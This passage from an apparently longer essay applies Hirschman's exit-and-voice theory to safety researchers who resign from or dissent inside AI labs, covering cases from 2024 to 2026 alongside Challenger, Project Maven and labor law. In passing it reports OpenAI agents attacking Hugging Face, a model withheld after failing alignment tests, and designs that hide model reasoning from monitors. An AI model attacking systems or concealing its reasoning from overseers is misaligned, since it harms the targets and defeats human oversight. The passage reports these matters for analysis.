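Now suppose that the ten resign in public, and that the thirty count each resignation as an objection. Ten is more than five, so all thirty speak up, and a third of the remaining ninety people object. The lab delays the release even though its strongest critics have left. Whether exit weakens or strengthens voice thus depends on the people in the middle, and on whether they hear about a departure as a protest or as a routine job change.

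### OpenAI in 2024

The safety departures from OpenAI in 2024 fit Hirschman's account of who leaves first. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on how to control AI much more capable than people, resigned in May and accused the company of putting safety behind "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI broke up his team, and within weeks he had joined Anthropic, much as the parents in Hirschman's example change schools.

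By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, were still there, according to Fortune (2024). The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April and was not a neutral observer. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving as part of a plan. He also said that there was a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what they could publish.

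The departures seem to have led to others. In October Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, resigned after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded his team, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that when the safety researcher Rosie Campbell left, she cited a change in the culture since so many important colleagues had gone. She also thought she could do more from outside. This resembles the invented team after its most worried members have left, except that at OpenAI some of the moderately worried left too.

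OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign exit agreements promising never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. The agreements made leaving and speaking out by far the most expensive of Barry's four combinations. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's vested shares.

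That was the clearest concession departing employees won that year. It concerned the terms of leaving, not the safety of the models, but it affected later disputes because people who left OpenAI in 2026 could say why they had left.

### February 2026

In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public statements, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Two of the statements differed in how specific their complaints were. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay about the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and faith, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody knows how to prevent. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* discusses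 her essay alongside the letter of Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards. Sharma warned of a "whole series of interconnected crises" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not name a decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong.

Altman had defended the advertisements a week earlier as a way to pay for free access, and there is no sign that Hitzig's essay changed his mind. Sharma's letter identified no particular decision for Anthropic to reverse or demand for his colleagues to support. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked its footnotes and closing poem, and suggested that his shares might have just vested. Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible" for a while. Writing as mrinank, in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said he had not expected the letter to spread so widely and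 had only wanted to say goodbye honestly. If so, it is unfair to judge it as a failed protest, but his case does not fit Hirschman's expectation that people who fear a public harm will leave and fight.

Other employees protested more quietly when they left. Before the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, he sent colleagues a message objecting to the direction of the company's economic research, according to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*. A few weeks after Hitzig, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics, resigned from OpenAI around the time of its Pentagon deal. She expressed deep respect for Altman and pride in what the team had built, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. Hirschman's scheme does not easily explain a person who is loyal and leaves anyway. Kalinowski may have been attached to the people and opposed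 to one decision.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 came closest to the East German pattern. He had worked on training models, not on safety, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

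Nolan notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time senior people still at the company publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

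If Marks is right, the most worried people stayed and a fairly junior colleague left. Hirschman's account of schools would not predict this, but his account of public harms might, since senior safety staff who think they reduce the risk have the most to lose by leaving. Anthropic also has few rivals that its staff consider more careful. Their staying helped the dissenters, because the people who could best confirm Coxon's claims were still at the company.

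His exit seems to have made public the voice that insiders were already exercising in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, in a message that The Irish Times reprinted. Within days, staff at other labs had voiced similar fears under their own names. The resignation gave those who remained an occasion to organize, though how they did so belongs to the study of voice.

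The effect on company policy is harder to judge. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. But the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face had already frightened the labs, and more than 1,300 employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI research. Nolan reports that both companies had already paused some training, partly in response. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than what they were prepared to do.

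Leaving cost Coxon money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. According to The Standard (2026), he left Anthropic before all his shares had vested, although he kept a stake in OpenAI that could be worth a great deal. At Stanford University in November, he called that stake "blood money" and said he liked money. After some ridicule, he promised to give the stake's whole value to AI safety organizations. He has since argued that only political action will slow the companies down, and he plans to work for a nonprofit, so Hirschman's prediction of a fight from outside held in his case.

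### Robinson

OpenAI lost a safety specialist when David Robinson resigned. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too risky to release, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he blamed the culture more than any rule. OpenAI follows a practice it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, finds problems and then strengthens its safeguards. Robinson thought this guaranteed failures, which would grow with the models' abilities, and he wanted labs to work more like nuclear power stations.

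Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* paraphrases Robinson as saying that he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the pace inside made this next to impossible. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he also argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, and that he had hired a public relations firm.

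OpenAI's shift towards caution came mostly before Robinson's essay. It had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September, after poor results in alignment tests, and had paused the training of its most advanced models, as Dnews also notes. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and that it was adding outside evaluators and better monitoring. Robinson may have influenced those plans, since he had worked there until the week before, but his essay cannot have caused the earlier decisions. A day before the essay, Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, had used internal messages to describe a victory for employees who had stayed.

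Robinson saw that resignations like his were losing their effect. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him calling his own "something of a cliché" and himself one of a "parade of former colleagues". Colleagues learn from a first resignation that somebody was worried enough to quit, but they learn much less from a twentieth unless the person knows something new or is the last one they expected to leave. Robinson's knowledge of the safety reports made his essay somewhat more informative.

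爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, describes one reader's proposal that everyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The proposal is reasonable, because a resignation that costs $2 million is better evidence of conviction than one that costs nothing. Disclosure would not show whether Robinson was right about OpenAI's culture, and a researcher who waits for her shares to vest before she speaks may only be following the reasoning in the worked example.

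### Zarkesh

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic without a public protest, then wrote a public protest about three months later. He had joined in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

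Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of rival companies. Anthropic justifies building the most powerful models partly by its distrust of the other companies that might lead, so the more charitably its staff think of those rivals, the harder it becomes to defend how fast Anthropic is moving. People who see themselves as altruists also find it very uncomfortable to ask whether their work does harm. Zarkesh says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

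In Hirschman's model, members know that the organization has declined and then choose a response. Zarkesh worked out a large part of his complaint only after he had left, during hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists. If this is common, a lab's employees can be sincere, informed and free to speak, and still not raise the most important objection because it doesn't occur to them. Outsiders would then need to hear from people who had left as well as those who had stayed. But people who leave have biases too. Someone who has given up a job at Anthropic has some reason to conclude that Anthropic does harm, and Zarkesh reports that his doubts grew stronger after he resigned.

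In his letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from improving models to safety. He also criticizes it for dropping a promise to pause development on its own under certain conditions, a change that took effect two weeks after Sharma's resignation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Amodei announced measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model at about the time the letter drew press attention. Zarkesh's exit probably didn't cause the delay to the training run, since he already praises it in the letter.

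Zarkesh wants the labs to trust one another more, and suggests that Amodei and Altman spend time talking. Coxon wants politicians to restrain both companies, and Robinson wants them to learn from the nuclear industry. Each combined exit with voice, so managers know much more than they would from a staff count. But the three diagnoses differ, so managers can easily answer the one that suits them.

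### Quitting or staying

Hirschman had little patience with the idea that a dissenter does good merely by staying. He drew on an account by James Thomson, a former member of President Johnson's administration, of how officials who doubted the Vietnam War came to stay on. Their colleagues let each doubter act as an official dissenter, who stated his objections at every meeting and felt that he had done his duty. Because they knew in advance what he would say, they could discount it. Johnson is said to have greeted one such adviser as "Mr Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman called this process the domestication of dissenters.

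Hirschman added that members find it even harder to leave an organization that harms the public. As its conduct becomes more dangerous, each member grows more convinced that she must stay to prevent something worse. The argument for staying is therefore strongest where the organization has behaved worst, and it includes no point at which she should leave. A safety researcher could use it to justify staying after every release she had opposed.

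The counterargument is that people who leave lose influence, and the 2024 departures give it some support. Neither Leike's team nor Brundage's survived its leader's resignation, and the people who remained had fewer allies. Leavers' knowledge of the models also goes out of date within months, while colleagues who stay see the next test results. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced a coalition of concerned AI staff after Coxon's exit, told those still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

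Staying does not guarantee influence, though. When Leike resigned in 2024, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a few months left of a two-year stint at OpenAI. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he had decided to spend that time on safety, for example by pushing for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that would identify text written by AI. OpenAI did not release a text watermark that year.

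The case for quitting depends a good deal on the job. A lab that loses a capabilities researcher loses some capability until it replaces her, perhaps with someone less worried, whereas one that loses a safety researcher loses some of its caution. Quitting therefore makes more sense for someone like Coxon than for someone like Hubinger. Robinson's case is harder to judge, because his safety reports could have either restrained the company or reassured the public while the company carried on as before. He left, and he was better placed than anyone outside to know which effect his reports had.

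Hubinger and Marks publicly endorsed much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs, which also affects the choice between leaving and staying. An employee who can speak that freely gives up information and access by leaving, and gains little freedom. At a lab that punishes such statements, leaving may be the only way to make them. Hubinger and Marks face a danger that Hirschman described. Their warnings will lose force if Anthropic's executives come to expect a grim forecast from them before each release and the company can point to their candour as a sign of its good faith.

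A dissenter can guard against domestication by deciding beforehand what would make her leave. She might write down that she will resign if the lab releases a model that has failed a particular test, and give the note to a colleague. This makes it harder for her to invent reasons for staying later, and it makes her threat more believable because backing down would embarrass her. It works less well against a slow decline in which no single decision crosses her line. The lab can also still easily replace a lone researcher.

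## Voice: dissent by staff who stay

Most people who disagree with their employer do not resign over it. Some complain to a manager, write a memo, sign a letter or refuse a task. Researchers have most closely studied what happens to these objections in organizations whose technical staff are employed to assess danger.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA managers attacked the evidence in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers left the line to confer, then returned and recommended launching. A seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

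For *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) studied NASA's archives, official investigators' transcripts and interviews of her own. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule, but they had mostly followed the rules. Heat first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981. After each later case, engineers investigated, explained the damage and classed the risk as acceptable, until damage the design had never allowed for seemed ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

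NASA's procedure also required numerical evidence. The Thiokol engineers could show that the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had the worst leak of hot gas past a seal. But hot gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so the managers considered the link with temperature unproven. A presidential commission later compared all the flights and found that heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Nobody had brought a chart that included the undamaged flights to the teleconference, and such a chart might have stopped the launch.

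Vaughan's book concerns a single decision, and some of her evidence is testimony given after a disaster, so it can't show how often sound objections fail because of procedure. It does show that an objection can fail even when nobody silences the objector. A tester at a frontier lab who finds a model's behaviour strange, but has no failed test to point to, is in much the same position as the Thiokol engineers.

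### Why people keep quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000) offers a theory of why many employees never voice disagreement. Managers dislike bad news about themselves. Many also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore centralize decisions and give employees few ways to raise criticism. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and newcomers learn this from them without testing it.

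That article contained no data. In 2003 Morrison and Milliken tested part of the theory with Patricia Hewlin by interviewing 40 employees, of whom 85 per cent recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Forty interviews are too few to show much about how common such silence is across the economy, but they suggest that people fear for their reputation at least as much as for their job.

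James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the unspoken rules behind this. They started with interviews at a large high-technology company, then turned what they heard into survey questions for other working adults. Five rules stood out:

- the boss will take criticism of a project personally
- you need solid data or a solution before you speak
- you should not go over the boss's head
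- you should not embarrass the boss in front of others
- speaking up hurts your career

People who believed these rules more strongly kept quiet more often, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences, such as how open people found their boss. They learn the rules from a lifetime of dealing with authority as well as from their current employer, so a lab's chief executive can sincerely invite criticism and still not hear much. The rule that staff need solid data before speaking up does particular harm when a danger is new, because the first person to notice it rarely has that data.

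### Retaliation

Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) surveyed and interviewed American whistleblowers. About two-thirds had lost their jobs or retired under pressure, and a similar share had received bad performance reviews. A spotless record and careful reporting did little to protect them, and retaliation was worse when the information they reported was more important.

These figures probably overstate the ordinary risk, because the whistleblowers researchers can find are often those whose cases went badly. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees federal employment rules, surveyed government staff at large in 1992 and 2010. Each time, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. These surveys are a better guide to an ordinary employee's risk, although they rely on employees' perceptions,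 and federal staff have more job protection than researchers at a private company.

### A formal channel for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its staff a procedure for what it calls differing professional opinions. An employee who thinks a decision is unsafe objects in writing. Three people review the objection, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a similar process for an imagined government project to build artificial general intelligence. She distinguishes channels that only report an objection to leaders, who need not reply, from those that have to resolve it, as the nuclear process does.

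A formal channel still leaves the decision with management. In 2013 Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that because of new findings about nearby faults, the plant should shut down until its operator could show that the equipment would survive an earthquake. The reviewers disagreed, and so did the official who heard his appeal. But unlike the engineers at Thiokol, Peck got a reasoned answer in writing, which outsiders could later check.

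Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has kept people from using such channels, and that reprisals sometimes follow even where an agency bans them. She suggests having a surrogate present the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. Anonymity is harder to keep at a lab, where perhaps four people know enough to raise a given objection. She also draws on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line. Managers then have to justify restarting it, rather than the worker having to justify the stop.

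### When dissent changes a decision

In 1995 the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli argued that whistleblowing works mostly when the person is credible and powerful, the evidence convinces, and the organization does not depend on the practice in question. Put together with the cases above, this suggests that dissent is most likely to change a decision if:

- the dissenters learn of the decision while others can still reverse it
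- their evidence meets the organization's usual standard, or those who want to go ahead have to prove their case
- the objection reaches someone who can change the decision and has not staked a reputation on it
- the organization needs the dissenters more than it needs the disputed project

The Thiokol engineers met only the timing condition, and barely. The burden of proof favored Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration. From 1960 she kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling its maker that the safety data were incomplete, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Her case is only a parallel, because she was a regulator reviewing a company's application, but at first she had no more proof of danger than the engineers had. The four conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are better treated as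 guesses to test on AI companies than as findings.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Staff found out, and in the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

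The condition about evidence hardly mattered, because the dispute was about whether to do the work at all. Bargaining power explains the result better. The contract was initially worth about $9 million, though executives hoped for far more. Google was also competing hard for the engineers who had signed the letter, and the letter reached people who could cancel the contract without much embarrassment.

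Later events support this reading. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government that it shared with Amazon. Size was not the only difference between the cases, because the protesters had occupied offices, which gave Google easier grounds for dismissal than a letter would have. In February 2025 Google also dropped the pledge on weapons it had made in 2018, once military work was worth more and staff had less power to object.

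### Open letters from AI staff

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that they said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The article also complained that they gave few details, but the agreements they described would have made it hard to give more.

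VentureBeat noted that the letter came a week after OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own directors. The letter probably had more effect on legislators than on OpenAI. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some safety staff at frontier labs when they report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Several groups had wanted such a law, so the letter was only part of the reason it passed. The law protects only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, so it may not protect a worried engineer on another team.

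The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was much larger in scale. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, one of its co-founders, some of Anthropic's co-founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed that a slowdown might be needed, and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta would not comment.

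Few of the signatories risked anything. Nobody asked a particular company to give up a particular model, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, counts 394 signatures from OpenAI. They show that the worry is common at the company, but because signing carried so little risk, they are weak evidence of how many employees would defy management. The signatories were not yet a faction, since hardly anyone inside the labs opposed them.

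The letter may still have mattered. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who went on to start another lab, said in ABC7's report that it helped to establish "common knowledge". A thousand people can each believe that the industry is moving too fast, yet assume their colleagues would find it odd to say so. Publishing the signers' names lets everyone see who agrees, and know that everyone else can see it too. This removes one cause of the silence that Morrison and Milliken described, but it doesn't prevent retaliation or change who has the power to decide.

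The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which a former OpenAI employee announced days after Coxon's resignation, has the more demanding aim. According to The Irish Times, it began as a side project and seeks to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". A campaign to make one company keep one promise would provoke the opposition that the July letter did not, and would better test how much signatures can achieve.

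### OpenAI's politics and Anthropic's bill

The best recent evidence that voice can work comes from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized, Curi reports. Lovely's account credits employees with the reversal. The plan met most of the conditions because staff knew about it in time, Brockman could cancel it himself, and OpenAI could build its models without it.

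The claim that staff changed OpenAI's position on legislation is weaker. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and the company give different reasons for the change. A late endorsement is consistent both with staff pressure and with a company backing a bill once it looks likely to pass.

Employees can't object to plans they don't know about. According to the podcast host Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary, acting through one court in Washington, could have halted the training of a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden much of the states' AI legislation. Wiblin objects that circulating it privately made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to resist. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, Amodei conceded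 that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states. As of Wiblin's account, it had not offered to let states halt a model, the point he cared about most. Public criticism won changes to the wording within weeks, and Anthropic's staff might have won them earlier if they had known about the draft.

### The dismissals of October 2026

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (The Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on safety and had objected to the company's direction from inside. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

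The quarrel behind the dismissals was about whether people can read an AI system's reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps to catch misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should keep this possible. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing models that would do more of their reasoning internally and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it.

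OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak became METR's technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. OpenAI's vice president for research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued that METR would see too little.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings.

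#### The two accounts

OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their full statement appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

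The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation. Each reports a different spoken one. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says managers objected to how he had done it. Balesni says they told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang says the stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. She also said staff were not authorized to use Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information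 to The Information.

At first, critics of the firings made stronger accusations than the three fired researchers did. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," said Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, quoted in Common Dreams. Wiblin thinks that three weak and different reasons, given at the same hour, were probably a pretext. Balesni later agreed, writing that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

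#### What is established

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three employees after a leak investigation, that the investigators asked to see the Signal chats, that the three had campaigned internally on the subject of the leaked story, or that OpenAI has not disclosed its evidence. No independent party has published a finding on whether any of them broke a rule, and OpenAI's motive for the dismissals is unproven.

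Some of the facts count against OpenAI. A company with a clear case could have given each dismissed employee a written reason, and the spokeswoman's remark about the email leaves Wang's dismissal with no public explanation. But an employer that thinks several people leaked together would naturally interview and dismiss them together, and it might find that each had broken a different rule. The investigators also questioned others whom OpenAI did not dismiss. Pachocki had publicly warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and hundreds of signatories of the July letter kept their jobs, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was retaliating for opinions alone.

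A third possibility is that the three were innocent and OpenAI was sincere. People who had argued for months against OpenAI adopting a certain design were the obvious suspects once a newspaper learned about it. Dissenters visibly have both a motive to leak and the knowledge to do so, which makes their ordinary contact with outsiders look like evidence.

Earlier dismissals at OpenAI are similarly ambiguous. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely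 false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Several disputed cases at one company are some reason for suspicion, but a large employer that guards its secrets will also fire some outspoken people who did what they were accused of.

The effect on colleagues does not depend on the motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they now fear talking to outside groups and raising safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but Detert and Edmondson's work makes it likely, because staff who can't tell what is allowed tend to be very cautious. Their fear could also damage outside auditing. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management, and that self-censorship is one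 of the risks of a review. Auditors will learn less from the same documents if the staff they talk to fear for their jobs.

The three mainly feared that OpenAI would use the affair to withdraw from METR. It had not done so by the time of the Journal's account. OpenAI said it had run a trial with METR and Redwood staff inside the company, although METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic had by then offered METR "employee-like access" but told its own staff not to share model architectures. The labs' rules agree in barring disclosure of architectures, which is what OpenAI suspected the three of revealing.

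A process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would have required a panel to answer Balesni's proposal on its merits, separately from any question about his conduct. At OpenAI he took it to colleagues, an executive and a director, none of whom had to decide on it. In their letter, the three asked for clear operating procedures for working with outside experts, which would help future staff more than a ruling on who was right.

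### One voice and many

A lone dissenter's influence depends on her evidence, her credibility and the patience of whoever hears her, while a group has influence because ignoring or replacing it would hurt the company. Wiblin thinks staff pressure works partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear they will struggle to keep and recruit talent if employees come to see them as villains. Only the first motive can help a dissenter who is alone and easy to replace.

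Groups also face the collective action problem that Barry saw in voice, often called the free-rider problem. Each person does best by letting others take the risk, so a campaign may fail even though everyone wants it to succeed. The economist Mancur Olson had analysed this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Being hard to replace can make dissent worthwhile for an employee, as an invented example shows. A lab has 2,000 employees, and each would pay $20,000 for a safer release schedule. Signing a demand brings awkward meetings and dimmer prospects, which each would pay $1,000 to avoid. One more signature raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $20 to the signer, so nobody signs. The lab also has twelve researchers without whom it can't train its next model. If one of them joins a threat to stop work, the chance of success rises by 5 points,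 which is worth $1,000 to her. The company wouldn't dare punish her, so she puts the harm of joining at only $500, and she joins.

Olson expected small groups to be better at collective action because each member can see that her own contribution matters. Loyalty to friends, pride and moral conviction also lead people to take part even when they stand to lose more than they gain, and a researcher who expects a catastrophe will value the outcome at far more than $20,000.

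But the people whose departure would hurt a lab most tend to be those who make its models more capable, and many of them may be happy with the present pace. Some of the most worried staff run evaluations or write policy, and a lab could get by without them for months. Executives can also break up a small group more cheaply than a large one, by offering each member more shares or a bigger computing budget. A researcher may accept such an offer without changing her mind about safety.

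### The proposal to organize

In November 2026, Scott Alexander proposed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that safety-minded staff at AI companies organize under American labor law. He reported that some of those who plan to stay are already interested, and that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is helping them. He supports the proposal with one claim about power and several about law.

Alexander argues that top AI researchers have power because they are scarce. Workers at a coffee chain need the law because their employer could replace them all, but if a dozen top AI researchers threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. As just described, though, the researchers who are worried may not be the ones who are irreplaceable.

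The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", meaning two or more employees acting together over their pay or conditions. This protection requires neither an election nor a recognized union. In a 1962 case, the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists without a union whose employer fired them after they walked out of a freezing workshop. Alexander concludes that the Act would protect two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" when they met, planned and made demands. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded hostile.

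This is correct but incomplete, because the Act excludes supervisors, people who use their own judgement to direct, discipline or reward others for the employer. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the most influential members of such a group might have no protection. The Act also forbids employers to dominate or finance a labor organization. A research council set up with a friendly chief executive's help could therefore be illegal, which matters because Alexander also recommends organizing to people who trust their leaders.

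#### Is safety a working condition?

The law protects strikes over working conditions, and Alexander acknowledges that a catastrophe for humanity doesn't count as a working condition merely because it would kill employees too. But he argues that many safety demands are also workplace demands, such as whistleblower protection, outside audits and enough staff on safety teams. His best example is AI that improves itself. It would take over AI researchers' jobs, so colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe might join a campaign about it.

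A group that campaigns against automated research as a threat to jobs may have to accept a settlement about jobs, and a company could meet its demand with generous severance pay while automating as fast as before. The law usually does not protect the most natural form of protest, which is refusing one assignment while still doing and being paid for the rest of the job. Researchers who declined to build a particular kind of model might therefore have to stop work altogether to be protected. The law also allows companies to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions.

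Alexander replies that legal protection matters little. Employees may strike over anything if they accept the risk of dismissal, and firing dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each would be ruinous and make national news. This is plausible for dozens of researchers, but when OpenAI fired three, it was national news for a week or two and the company stood by its decision.

#### Across companies

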